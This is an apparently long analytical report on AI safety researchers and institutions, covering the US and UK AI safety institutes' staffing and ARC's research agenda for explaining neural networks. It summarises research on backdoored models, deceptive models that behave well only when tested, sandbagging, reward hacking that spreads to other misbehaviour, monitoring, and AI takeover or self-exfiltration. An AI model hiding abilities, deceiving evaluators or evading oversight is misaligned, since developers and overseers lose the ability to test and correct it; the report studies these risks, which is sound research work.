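The technical report on Claude names the two institutes on its title page but no individuals, so it is hard to separate Christiano's work from that of his colleagues. His job description included designing and conducting tests, and he was the technical lead, so he probably had a large say in the American half of the joint tests. The OpenAI Foundation also credits him with work at the institute on evaluating models and on ways to reduce their risks. The foundation had reason to praise a new board member, but its account matches his official duties.

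The guidance is also consistent with his duties, though there is no public record of which parts he wrote. The date he stopped being technical lead is not public, so he may no longer have been in that position during the later evaluations. He cannot take credit for the British results, and some of the American results depended on specialists from other agencies.

Another researcher with testing experience could probably have run similar tests, since most of the American ones used existing public benchmarks. Christiano's advantage may have been knowing what to test and how a weak test can mislead, though that kind of judgement is hard to see in a published report.

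### Cuts and changes of director

The institute's position became insecure soon after the joint tests. Kelly announced in early February 2025 that she was leaving, a few weeks after President Trump returned to office. Later that month, *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency* (Meyer, 2025) described reports that the administration would dismiss up to 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees, targeting those on probation, which usually lasts a year in US agencies.

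Most of the institute's staff were still on probation, and Christiano had been there for only ten months. Meyer thought the cuts might end the institute. It survived, and Christiano was still its technical lead after the renaming in June. But the threat showed how little protection new technical staff had. Someone who had left a well-paid job at an AI company could lose their government job within a year, for reasons unrelated to their work.

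In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, an alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, as director. At OpenAI he had led a well-known study of whether a weak AI model can supervise the training of a stronger one, a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. According to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher to Direct Federal* (2026), Burns was still completing the formalities of joining when the department replaced him with Chris Fall. Fall had run the Office of Science at the Department of Energy in Trump's first term.

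A department official said only that the department had decided to go in a different direction. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that officials removed Burns after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. If so, this was a harder obstacle than the conflict-of-interest rules, because Christiano could resign from Anthropic's Trust but Burns could not change where he had worked. Many senior alignment researchers have worked at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, so a government that rejects people because of a former employer will have few to choose from.

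Fall held the post for about three months. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported his departure on 21 July, and the director of NIST, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, had led NIST for only three weeks. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but the department had not done so by early November.

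### The end of public reports

By then the centre had also suddenly stopped publishing its research on the safety of AI systems, and in August 2026 Congress began asking why, according to the Associated Press story on ABC News. The centre had also lost staff, though the story does not give a number. OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that people at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this will let politics influence the centre's findings, or that the White House will keep quiet about results that embarrass the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps a larger budget.

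More immediately, the loss of public reports prevents outsiders from seeing how much the scores depend on the testers' choices, as they could in 2024, when the institutes published their methods. NIST's defenders had hoped that it would turn good tests into public standards, but other laboratories cannot adopt tests they have not seen.

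## The Alignment Research Center without Christiano

When Paul Christiano joined the US institute in April 2024, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) lost its founder and the main source of its ideas. Jacob Hilton, one of its first researchers, led the work until Christiano returned as executive director in 2026. ARC is small and pursues a single agenda, so it is the clearest test of whether an agenda can continue without its founder. The test is imperfect because Christiano resumed contributing to ARC's research before he announced his return.

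ARC wants to explain a neural network's behaviour by analysing its weights, the numbers the network learns in training. It would use the explanation to predict how the network will behave in new conditions, then train the network to remove any predicted behaviour that is unwanted. The main worry is a model that behaves well only because it believes it is being tested. Such a model could pass every test, but an explanation of its good behaviour would include that belief, so ARC could use the explanation to predict how the model would behave if the belief changed.

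### A failure that happens once in a billion answers

Suppose a model fails catastrophically once in a billion answers, and a tester samples a million of them. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − 10⁻⁹)^1,000,000, or about 99.9%. A perfectly safe model would also show no failures, so the tester can hardly distinguish the two. With 95% confidence, the tester can say only that the failure rate is below about three in a million, which is 3,000 times the true rate. If people send the model a billion requests a day, it will fail about once a day.

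Now suppose an analysis of the weights shows that the model fails only when three independent conditions hold at once. If each holds in one answer in a thousand, the failure rate is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a billion. The same million answers contain about 1,000 examples of each condition, enough to estimate each rate with a typical error of about 3% and the product with an error of about 5%.

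Eric Neyman, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, gives a more extreme version in *Competing with sampling* (2025), where failure requires three conditions that each hold one time in a million. Estimating the failure rate by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ answers, while someone who knew the structure would need about three million.

This estimate depends on the conditions being independent. If whatever causes the first condition also causes the other two, the model could fail as often as once in a thousand answers, a million times the estimate. ARC presumes independence until there is a reason not to, and revises the estimate whenever an analysis of the network reveals a connection. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) set out this kind of reasoning in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* and asked whether anyone could turn it into a reliable algorithm.

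ARC calls an estimate mechanistic if it never relies on the assumption that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Suppose a rough analysis suggests that a network's average output is 0, but the network outputs 1 on each of 100 tested inputs. Sampling would put the average close to 1. A mechanistic estimate would include those 100 outputs but stay at 0 for all the other inputs until the network's structure provided a reason to change it. This is sensible for a model that might be behaving well because it is being tested, though it seems perverse for an ordinary program.

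The explanations need not make sense to people. Neyman expects them to be about as large and unreadable as the network itself, with an algorithm to turn them into predictions. Most interpretability research aims instead for a partial account that a person can follow.

### Papers from 2024

ARC published a burst of research in the six months after Christiano left, and some of it was his. The clearest example is *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (September 2024), which Christiano wrote with Hilton, Victor Lecomte and Mark Xu. *Backdoor defense* is about hidden changes that make a model misbehave on a particular input, called the trigger. According to a footnote, Christiano did his work on the paper at ARC before April.

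They studied a game between an attacker and a defender:

1. The attacker picks a function and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance picks one input from that distribution as the trigger.
3. The attacker changes the function so that it gives a different answer on the trigger but on no more than a small share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either the original function with an ordinary input or the changed function with the trigger, and has to say which.

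A defender with unlimited computing power can use random examples to learn the correct answer for the suspicious input, then compare it with the function's answer. The chance of a mistake is proportional to ε times the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a class of functions is. The defence therefore works if the backdoor affects few enough inputs.

If certain common cryptographic assumptions hold, an attacker can scramble a general program so thoroughly that no defender with realistic computing power can detect the trigger. Simpler classes of programs are easier to defend. For decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, the defender needs only the time it takes to run the tree once, if all inputs are equally likely.

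The result about general programs matters for ARC's plan because a model that learned to deceive its developers would resemble one with a backdoor. If inspecting the finished weights can be hopeless in the worst case, the alternative is to watch the structure form during training. In ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), Michael Winer, a physicist who joined the research later, gives this as the reason ARC plans to monitor training.

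The next month ARC published a paper without Christiano as an author, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024). Wu and Hilton tested methods for estimating how often a small language model would produce a particular word or word fragment when the true rate was between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. To find the true rates, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs, while each method was limited to 65,536 runs of the model.

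One group of methods searched for inputs that produced the rare output, then adjusted their estimates to account for the search. Another, closer to ARC's agenda, split the model's internal state into two parts and treated them as independent. These methods paired every sample of one part with every sample of the other, turning 65,536 real samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. Both groups beat ordinary sampling, but searching for inputs worked better.

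Wu and Hilton plainly reported this disappointing result for ARC's own approach. They still preferred the second group of methods for the long run, because a search fails when the dangerous input is too hard to find. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) found weaknesses in both groups. For the rarest outputs, the searches often found nothing and estimated zero, while the independence method tended to overestimate.

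Gabriel Wu, the first author, was a former ARC intern, so Hilton was still able to bring junior researchers into the work. It is unclear whether the project began before or after Christiano left.

### Matching sampling

The agenda changed most in 2025, when Christiano was at the US institute. Early that year ARC tried to state precisely a belief on which its whole programme depends. The mathematician Timothy Gowers had proposed that if an outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. If the digit 3 made up 11% of the digits of π, for instance, mathematicians would expect to find an explanation, even if they couldn't prove it. ARC believes the same of neural networks, that if a trained network does far better on its task than a random one, something in its structure must explain why.

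The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this belief into a conjecture about circuits that scramble a string of 3n bits and can be run backwards. When n = 10, just over a million inputs end in ten zeros. In a random circuit, each has about a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that also ends in ten zeros, so there should be about 1,024 matches. The chance of no matches is about e⁻¹⁰²⁴, so a circuit with none must have some special structure. ARC conjectures that a fast checking program exists that accepts at least one short hint for each circuit with no matches, but rejects every hint for 99% of random circuits.

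ARC says it might lose faith that neural networks are explainable in its sense, and move to a new research direction, if the conjecture turned out to be false.

Later in 2025, ARC set a standard for how good explanations need to be, called the matching sampling principle. It holds that for any kind of network there is a mechanistic estimator that, given a suitable explanation, is at least as accurate as sampling with the same amount of computation. With the computation needed for 1/ε² runs of the network, the estimator's average squared error must be at most ε² times the variance of the network's output. The estimator has to handle a question chosen at random from many, so the explanation can't simply contain the answer.

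A more practical version requires ARC to find the explanation during training, in about the time training takes. This would roughly double the cost of training, an increase Neyman considers small if it avoids catastrophe. He expects an estimator that only matches sampling in the worst case to do much better on trained networks, because they have so much structure to exploit.

The new standard gave researchers problems they could solve. By the end of 2025, ARC had methods that competed with sampling for several random mathematical objects, such as the overlap of randomly chosen half-spaces and the permanent of a random matrix. It also had promising results for random multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks that alternate between multiplying by a table of weights and applying a fixed function to each number.

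Wu, Lecomte and colleagues published the full results in May 2026 in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. Their method starts from the distribution of the inputs and calculates an approximate distribution for each layer in turn, without running any inputs through the network. It tracks averages, variances, correlations between pairs of neurons and, for more accuracy, relationships among larger groups. To reach an error of about ε in a network with n neurons in each layer, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², while the new method takes time proportional to n/ε² if the target error is small enough. Its advantage therefore grows with the width of the network.

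In experiments on networks with 256 neurons per layer, the best versions of ARC's method were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling when the network had two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times as efficient when it had four. With eight layers, the most detailed version was worse than sampling. The method did especially well on rare events. Sampling with 5,695 inputs is worse than guessing zero once the true probability falls below 1 in 5,695. With a similar amount of computation, ARC's method had an error under 30% for events 100 times rarer, about 1 in 570,000.

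These results are limited because all the networks had random weights. A random network hasn't learned anything, so it has no skills to explain and can't deceive anyone. Wu and colleagues could use their method to train a small network to imitate another small one, but this was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. They also say their guarantees stop applying once a network is partly trained, because training gives the weights a structure that the method doesn't account for.

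Winer acknowledges that ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial case of finding structure in a network and passing it to an estimator, and writes that continued failure at this "will be a huge red flag". He says the organisation has spent little time on real-world data, such as what people type into a chatbot, and less on what behaviour to reward. An older idea, mechanistic anomaly detection, would flag cases where a model seems to do well for the wrong reasons. It is mostly on hold because nobody has managed to state it as a precise conjecture.

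### Before and after April 2024

Hilton's *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, from October 2024, lists all of the Alignment Research Center's most significant published research. The list begins with a 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows. For example, a model that watches a bank through a camera might know that a burglar has tampered with the camera, yet still predict footage in which everything looks fine. The list includes nothing from 2023, so a simple count of publications would suggest that ARC did better without its founder.

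| Period | Main publications | Christiano's recorded part |
|---|---|---|
| April 2022 to April 2024 | *Formalizing the presumption of independence*; four blog posts in late 2022, mostly on anomaly detection; prizes for problems about completing matrices (2023) | First author of the paper; announced the prizes |
| April to October 2024 | Christiano and colleagues on backdoors; Wu and Hilton on rare outputs; a paper on the properties a good estimator should have; posts on measuring explanations and on tail risk | Work on the backdoor paper, done before he left |
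| November 2024 to December 2025 | The no-coincidence conjecture; the matching sampling principle | None recorded |
| January to mid-2026 | Wu and colleagues on random networks; a post on random products; a public contest to improve on ARC's estimation methods | Joint senior author of the paper on random networks |

The comparison is unfair to Christiano. Theoretical work can take years to publish, so part of the burst of publications in 2024 came from research he had led. In 2023 he was also busy with the project that became METR and with advisory posts elsewhere. ARC paused hiring in January 2024, three months before he left, and gave no reason.

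The work of 2025 is better evidence. Late that year, Neyman wrote that ARC was making conceptual and theoretical progress "at the fastest pace that I've seen" since he first interned there in 2022. He was recruiting for ARC at the time, but his comparison includes almost two years under Christiano. The 2026 paper credits *Competing with sampling* to Neyman, Hilton, Lecomte, Winer, Wilson Wu and George Robinson. Neither Christiano nor Xu, who had understood the agenda best, is on the list. Other people had therefore begun to choose the problems, which seems to be the hardest part of a leader's job to replace.

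They had learned much of it from Christiano. Neyman interned in 2022 and that November coauthored the paper on the presumption of independence, whose appendix introduced the method that Wu and colleagues extended to random networks. A founder's departure does less damage after two or three years of this kind of mentoring than it would before anyone else could do the work.

ARC doesn't seem to have published annual staff numbers. An early staff list in LessWrong's *Alignment Research Center (ARC)* names three researchers (Christiano, Xu and Hilton) and one person in operations. Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations*, part of an outside survey of the field, estimates that one to ten full-time equivalents work on this agenda. The 2026 paper has six authors, including Christiano. The research staff therefore seems to have grown slightly during his absence, or at least not to have shrunk.

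*My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), by a physicist who spent two weeks there that December, describes something like a university computer science group, with regular meetings and a lot of arguing at whiteboards. New researchers usually start with a ten-week visit, and ARC offers some of them a permanent job afterwards. ARC gave the physicist small projects suited to his background in statistical physics. This was easier because ARC's problems in 2025 were narrower, and a newcomer could work on random networks without first learning the whole research plan.

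### Who understood the plan

David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, both before and after Christiano left. He volunteered to write public explanations of the agenda. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), published after he moved to the European AI Office, Matolcsi says he kept postponing this because he could not describe the plan in a way that sounded right to Christiano and Xu. He "never managed to fully understand" their thinking, and he left very sceptical that the agenda could work.

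His account shows how much of a research agenda can remain known to only two people, even in a group small enough to share a room. But it is only partly about Christiano's departure. Xu stayed on after April 2024, and the agenda may simply have been vague, since Matolcsi could not work out the plan even after six months with Christiano.

Matolcsi's main objection was that if ARC's algorithm could accept some facts without explaining them, it might also accept "this model always tells the truth", even if the model was deceptive. ARC would have to accept some facts as given because they have no deeper explanation, such as "Obama" often following "Barack" in English text. At the time, ARC thought it might have to treat some facts about chess the same way, such as a queen being worth about nine pawns.

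In 2026 someone who described himself as back at ARC, evidently Christiano, replied that the plan had changed. ARC now hopes to explain everything inside a well-defined computation, including the value of a queen, and to accept as given only simple facts about outside data. The claim "This model always tells the truth" is about as complicated as the model itself, so an algorithm that prefers simple facts would not accept it. He said ARC lacked a clear view on some of these questions in 2025 and that its answers were now bolder and easier to prove wrong.

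By Christiano's own account, the plan became much clearer while he spent most of his working time elsewhere. It is hard to say how much credit he deserves. In a reply soon after Matolcsi's post, ARC mentioned that Christiano still seemed to think he could resolve the objections, so he and ARC were evidently talking. By May 2026 he was joint senior author of a paper that listed him with an ARC email address. An earlier version of that paper had already been peer reviewed, so he had probably been working with the group for at least several months.

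The UK institute's Alignment Project paid for some of the research on random networks, and Geoffrey Irving commented on drafts of the paper.

### Why Christiano returned

In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano announced that he was executive director again and that Hilton would stay as vice president of research. He planned to spend most of the next six months on the research agenda. He expected ARC to grow quickly. He was hiring a chief of staff, who would take over most of the management, and someone to automate more of the research with AI.

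His argument starts from what he estimates is a 20 to 30% chance that today's methods will stop working before AI becomes "broadly superhuman". He divides most current research into three kinds: shaping how models generalise from their training, preventing harmful behaviour with monitoring and similar controls, and detecting misalignment. He thinks all of it is valuable but fears that all three could fail together.

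Very capable models might learn to do whatever training rewards, however developers adjust the details. Humans might then be unable to recognise a harmful action even when another AI system points it out. Better detection would reveal this problem but not solve it. Developers could slow down, but he expects this to give them months or years rather than decades, and much of that time would be spent on emergencies. He therefore wants some people to prepare a different method in advance.

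Christiano thinks the safety community undervalues such work, and the small number of people working on ARC's agenda is some evidence for this. But the number could also be small because good researchers looked at the agenda and doubted it would succeed, as Matolcsi did. Funding is less scarce now that Resolution has its large grant for work that includes mechanistic explanation.

He describes ARC's plan as two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks very likely. The second is that finding the explanation for a network's behaviour is not much harder than training the network. He gives the second bet less than even odds, though he takes some hope from the history of mathematics, because people have usually managed to explain the surprising patterns they discovered.

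Overall, he gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers unnecessary. He estimates that its work over the next few years would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent, for example from 20% to 19.6%. If all of that benefit came from full success, success would reduce the risk by about four percentage points (0.4 divided by 10%). That may seem small for a method he calls transformative, but someone else might find the same method later without ARC, and some of the risk would remain even with it.

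These numbers are the founder's judgement, given in a recruiting post with no calculation shown. They are modest for such a post, though, and he adds that if ARC fails, there is a significant chance it will know within 6 to 12 months. That is a shorter deadline than researchers who have worked on a problem for years usually offer.

### Objections and replies

One commenter thought the 20 to 30% estimate made no sense, arguing that modern AI systems are already misaligned, so existing methods have failed and it is odd to say they will probably keep working. Christiano answered that by "break down" he meant that nobody could get competitive work out of an AI system without it taking over. He said that present systems are not at that point and that developers could push existing methods much harder than they do.

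Christiano acknowledged that his answer supports one of the main arguments against working on something like ARC. If existing methods could work but developers apply them badly, another researcher might do more good by helping to apply them well. The choice depends on whether developers' skill or the methods themselves are the greater limit, and his figures imply that he considers both serious dangers. When another commenter asked how his answer fitted with a similar 20 to 30% chance of takeover, he said that people might still avoid disaster if the methods failed, by finding new ones or by agreeing not to build uncontrollable AI.

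Other questions were about how ARC's explanations would be useful if nobody could read them. When a commenter asked about chess programs, Christiano replied that an explanation should make it possible to predict how often one program beats another from a given position, with less computation than playing the games. The explanation would never include a statement that a program wasn't trying to win, but the predicted chance of winning would fall in games where the program wasn't trying, because the explanation has to include the mechanism by which trying leads to victory.

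He would handle a takeover attempt the same way, by asking for the probability that something would look horribly wrong if people investigated an incident. That probability should jump when the model starts trying to take over. The method would miss a takeover so thorough that an investigation would find nothing, and he admits he has not solved this problem.

Another commenter objected that alignment isn't a property of a model. Whether an employee has followed a manager's wishes depends on what the manager wanted, what the manager didn't know, and who else the decision affected. A complete account of the employee's brain wouldn't settle the question, and the same is true of a network's weights and the equivalent question for AI. This is a good reason to doubt that ARC's methods could solve alignment alone. The objection matters less for the failures that worry Christiano most, such as a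 model seizing control of its developer's computers, because nearly everyone would agree that those are bad. In a reply to someone else, he said that ARC's account of how to refer to things in the outside world was far from complete.

The same person asked why a model could not learn to fool the explanation, just as it might fool a test. Christiano answered that a deceptive model can control its behaviour to match an honest model's exactly throughout training, but would find it much harder to hide how it produces that behaviour from a method that follows the computation. This is plausible, but only if the method captures everything the model has learned, and ARC cannot yet do that even for very small models. Christiano said that explaining AlgZoo, a collection of tiny trained networks, would be a huge milestone. One of these networks has 432 parameters, while the largest language models have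 trillions.

One sceptic called the project a bet on P = NP, the claim that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Christiano said that the project might well fail but that it was not really related to P = NP. The suspicion is understandable, since ARC's no-coincidence conjecture would be equivalent to a similarly unlikely claim, NP = coNP, if it required the checking program to reject every hint for all random circuits that lack the special property. ARC requires only 99%, which may make the conjecture much easier to satisfy.

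He did not reply to two concerns in the thread. One was whether the approach would still work for AI systems that keep learning after release. The other was that a compact explanation of how a model works might help people build more capable AI more cheaply. This second concern is reasonable because Wu and colleagues themselves say that training with mechanistic estimates might match or improve on the efficiency of ordinary training.

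### His other positions

Since returning to ARC, Christiano has continued to work one day a week at the US centre, and he said he might increase his advisory work again later. He also sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, having led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021.

The board seat gives Christiano a say in how a leading developer handles safety, which neither ARC nor the US centre could offer. It also takes time from the research he went back to lead, and it could complicate ARC's dealings with developers. ARC wants access to AI models to automate its work, and one likely supplier is the company he now helps oversee.

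## Alignment researchers hired below director level in the UK

The people who kept ARC running had learned from Christiano over several years. The UK institute had no such group when it opened, so it had to hire researchers trained by other organisations. This section covers where it found six who joined below director level and what they did next.

| Name | Before the institute | Work at the institute | Latest recorded post |
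|---|---|---|---|
| Joseph Bloom | Co-founder, Decode Research | Interpretability, later oversight and monitoring | Head of Model Transparency, UK institute |
| Asa Cooper Stickland | Postdoctoral researcher, New York University (NYU) | Control; deliberately misaligned models | Research scientist, UK institute |
| Robert Kirk | Doctoral student, University College London (UCL) | Misuse, later tests of alignment | Acting lead of the alignment red-teaming sub-team, UK institute |
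| Tomek Korbak | Honesty training, Anthropic | Control and safety cases | Technical staff, OpenAI |
| Jacob Pfau | Doctoral student, NYU | Scalable oversight and alignment safety cases | Co-founder, Resolution |
| Alexandra Souly | Machine learning student, UCL; intern at an alignment research centre | Misuse safeguards, later tests of alignment | Red Team researcher, UK institute |

These six researchers are easy to trace because most mentor newcomers or write on research forums, so they probably do more mentoring than their average colleague.

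### Who trained them

Several of these researchers had studied or worked at the same few places. MATS's *Asa Cooper Stickland* lists a doctorate at Edinburgh, a MATS placement with the alignment researcher Owain Evans, and a postdoc with Sam Bowman at NYU. Korbak had also worked with Bowman as a visitor at NYU, according to MATS's *Tomek Korbak*. Pfau was an NYU doctoral student, and Kirk and Souly both studied at UCL. Bloom's mentor at MATS was Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind.

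It is harder to tell whether the senior appointments attracted any of them. Irving wrote in October 2024 that people often asked why he had joined the government because they were thinking of doing the same. Pfau is the most likely example, since he was already working on scalable oversight, Irving's subject, and later left with Irving to start Resolution. Xander Davies, Gal's doctoral student, leads the Red Team, which Irving and Gal have both advised. Bloom probably had other reasons for joining, since he came from interpretability, which neither Irving nor Gal was known for.

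### Changes of subject

Korbak moved furthest from alignment in the narrow sense. *Tomek Korbak*, a profile by the nonprofit FAR.AI, describes his early research on training language models to follow human preferences. In one project, people commented on a model's answers and the model learned from the improved versions. Later, at Anthropic, he trained models to be honest. At the institute he worked on control, which means containing models instead of aligning them. He now works at OpenAI, monitoring AI agents for misalignment, so his change of subject seems permanent.

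Kirk moved from alignment to misuse and back. His doctorate was about how trained models generalise, which is close to the question of whether good behaviour in training will continue elsewhere. At the institute he worked on misuse, including joint papers with outside researchers. His FAR.AI profile, *Robert Kirk*, lists one on 16 unsolved technical problems in managing the risks of open-weight models and another on attacks against safeguards that use several layers of filters. According to MATS, he then became acting lead of the sub-team that tests models' alignment. Souly made a similar move. According to MATS's *Alexandra Souly (Alex)*, she has worked on two misuse tests, StrongREJECT and AgentHarm, as well as on alignment.

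Kirk's sub-team looks for signs that a model would deceive people, sabotage research or copy itself out of its developer's control. This is evaluation, but the sub-team also works with companies' safety staff to improve how they train and monitor their models. Cooper Stickland's work is also hard to classify. He studies "model organisms", which are models that researchers train to misbehave in order to study the causes and test possible remedies.

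By hiring Pfau and Bloom, the government clearly paid for more alignment research. Pfau could work on debate at the institute while still enrolled at NYU, and Bloom got a team.

### Pay

In 2026 UK AISI was offering most technical recruits between £65,000 and £145,000 a year, according to its *Expression of Interest*. This pay combines a base salary with a technical allowance. At the top level, the base salary is £74,605 and the allowance is £70,395. The institute also pays 28.97% of the base salary into a pension, or about £21,600 a year at that level. *Sub Team Lead*, a UK AISI advertisement for someone to set the control team's agenda and mentor its researchers, gives a range of £105,000 to £145,000.

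Anthropic pays far more than the institute for similar work in London. In January 2026, it offered a base salary of £250,000 to £270,000 for research on control and deliberately misaligned models, the subjects of Cooper Stickland's work. Later that year, it advertised a salary of £260,000 to £370,000 for the role *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*. The bottom of that range is £115,000 above the institute's top salary, and employees also get shares. Applicants needed some research experience but not a doctorate.

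However, few institute researchers can have had a standing offer of this kind. Anthropic was hiring for its London team only opportunistically and gave priority to San Francisco. Some people also accept the lower pay. By November 2026 the institute had a new research director, Pawan Mudigonda, from Google DeepMind. He had worked on AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to design algorithms.

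Public sector pay rules and the politics of paying officials far more than ministers probably hold salaries down more than AISI's total budget does. AISI puts its funding at £66 million a year. If all of its roughly 100 technical staff earned the top salary and pension, they would cost about £17 million, a quarter of the budget, though computing, other staff and grants take up much of the rest.

Bloom sees an advantage in the gap. He argues that more senior staff at the institute are more likely to be people who could work for a leading AI company and have chosen not to, so they have little reason to please the companies they test. He concedes that junior staff may hope for a company job later. Bloom was recruiting when he made this argument, but his concession matters because junior researchers run many of the tests and have the most to gain financially from leaving.

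### Staff numbers and departures

The Cognitive Revolution put the institute's technical staff at roughly 100 in 2026, compared with 23 in February 2024, though the later figure may include engineers who weren't counted in the earlier one.

These totals don't show turnover, because they would be the same whether 10 people had left or 50. The institute does not appear to publish a turnover rate. Two of the six researchers in the table have left, Korbak for a company and Pfau for a nonprofit. Alex Holness-Tofts of the Alignment Team also went to Resolution. People with public profiles may be more likely than their colleagues to get outside offers, so a third is not a reliable estimate of turnover across the whole staff.

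Profiles can also be out of date. MATS's profile of Jacob Pfau still lists his post at the institute, so similar entries for Kirk and Cooper Stickland are weak evidence that they stayed. The evidence that Souly and Davies stayed is stronger, since both worked on the institute's investigation of Mythos 5 in autumn 2026.

When Korbak moved to OpenAI, the institute lost someone who understood AI control. OpenAI gained a specialist in a kind of safeguard that it has since put into use, and the institute's Control Red Team now tests companies' internal monitors. A government that trains people to find weaknesses in company safeguards may benefit the public by improving those safeguards, even if the people later leave. But researchers who expect to make the same move may go easier on a future employer, though no public evidence suggests that Korbak did.

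### Joseph Bloom's interpretability team

Bloom had no conventional research post before he entered government. He studied computational biology and statistics in Melbourne, then taught himself alignment research, much of which is open to anyone with a computer. He described himself on the funding site Manifund as an independently funded engineer studying the internal workings of AI agents. He also ran the careers programme at ARENA, a training course for alignment engineers.

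His main contribution was to tools that other researchers use. He maintained TransformerLens, a software package that lets researchers record and change what happens inside a language model as it runs. He also co-founded Decode Research, the nonprofit behind SAELens, a package for training sparse autoencoders.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network meant to make a larger one easier to understand. At each step, a language model holds its intermediate results as a long list of numbers, x. The autoencoder approximates x as a sum of features, x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + ..., where each d is a fixed pattern and each f is its strength. In the simplest version, training minimises the squared error plus a penalty, λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + ...), which pushes most of the strengths to zero. One example in Decode Research's *SAELens* approximates a list of 2,304 numbers using about 16,000 possible features. If only a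 few dozen are active at a time, and each has a recognisable meaning, a researcher can see roughly what the model is representing.

Decode Research also runs Neuronpedia, a website for looking up such features. It began in 2023 with a game in which players wrote explanations of individual neurons. Players submitted more than 10,000 explanations, and half scored higher than GPT-4's. In *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*, Lin (2025) credits Bloom with the decision in early 2024 to drop the game and build tools for researchers. By March 2025 the site held more than 60 million features from 11 models.

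Bloom probably joined the institute around the beginning of 2025. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) still listed him at Decode Research that January. By April, he was running the institute's White Box Evaluations Team, which he described as primarily an interpretability team working on deceptive alignment, the risk that a model only pretends to share its developers' goals. "White box" methods use a model's internals as well as its answers.

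The team's first big subject was sandbagging, in which models hide their abilities. Bloom, Taylor and seven colleagues published preliminary results in *White Box Control at UK AISI* in July 2025. That December the team reported on an exercise in which a red team trained models to sandbag and a blue team tried to detect them. UK AISI said the ten detection methods had mixed success.

The team also studied how misalignment arises. Satvik Golechha, Sid Black and Bloom tested whether a model that learns to exploit flaws in its training rewards starts to misbehave in other ways, and found that it did to some extent. According to Black, they released the code, data and trained models. Other posts from the team were about models that recognise alignment tests and behave better because of it.

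By 2026 Bloom's group was called Model Transparency, and its remit had widened to oversight in general, including whether people can monitor a model's reasoning and whether auditors can detect scheming. The group tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release and in May published a report on how AI systems could become harder to oversee. Bloom built interpretability tools before joining government, but interpretability is now one of several methods he uses. This suits an institute that has to test the latest models with whatever methods work, but it leaves less time for basic research on interpretability.

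Bloom thinks the work could matter whether or not governments become willing to regulate AI strictly. If they do, they will need officials who know which rules would work. If they don't, his team can still show companies where their safety arguments are weak and make better methods easier to adopt. He also says the team writes down its predictions before running experiments, which is useful in a field where almost any result is easy to explain afterwards.

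### What happened to Bloom's earlier projects

Other people took over the software. Bryce Meyer and Jonah Larson now maintain TransformerLens. *SAELens* (Bloom, Tigges and colleagues, 2024) went through a major rewrite and had 58 contributors by December 2025. *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026) names David Chanin as SAELens's active developer and describes new Neuronpedia projects with Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

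Bloom had worked with Chanin before the move. According to MATS's page *Joseph Bloom*, he mentored *A Is for Absorption*, a paper with Chanin as first author from LASR, another training programme for AI safety researchers. *A Is for Absorption* identified a flaw in sparse autoencoders. A feature for words that start with E, for instance, might be active for most such words but not for "Europe", because a more specific feature for "Europe" has absorbed it. The same flaw in a feature for lying could cause a monitor to miss some lies.

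Golechha, another coauthor, later joined Bloom at the institute and worked with him there. A different collaborator on the paper kept Bloom's software going.

Open-source tools are easier to hand over than a research agenda like ARC's, because the code and documentation are public and a new maintainer doesn't need to know what the founder was thinking. Bloom's departure was still a loss, because Decode Research is small and he had chosen Neuronpedia's direction as well as written code. But the project grew after he left, and there is little sign that interpretability research suffered much.

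### Mentoring, joint papers and grants

Institute staff mentor newcomers outside the government as well as their own junior colleagues. Kirk, Souly, Pfau, Davies and Cooper Stickland have all been MATS mentors, and Cooper Stickland has also mentored for two similar programmes, SPAR and Pivotal. Jacob Merizian, who co-wrote the sandbagging update, has also been a mentor. He leads a workstream at the institute and, according to the MATS page *Jacob Merizian*, has a background in interpretability.

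MATS had about 90 fellows and 40 mentors in the summer of 2024, or just over two fellows per mentor. Six institute mentors taking two fellows each would train about 12 people per cohort. That is substantial for a small field, though some of those mentors might have mentored as many people in another job.

*Reflections on AISI* recommends the institute to people early in their careers, partly because experienced research leaders would mentor them. Irving's own departure weakened that reason to join.

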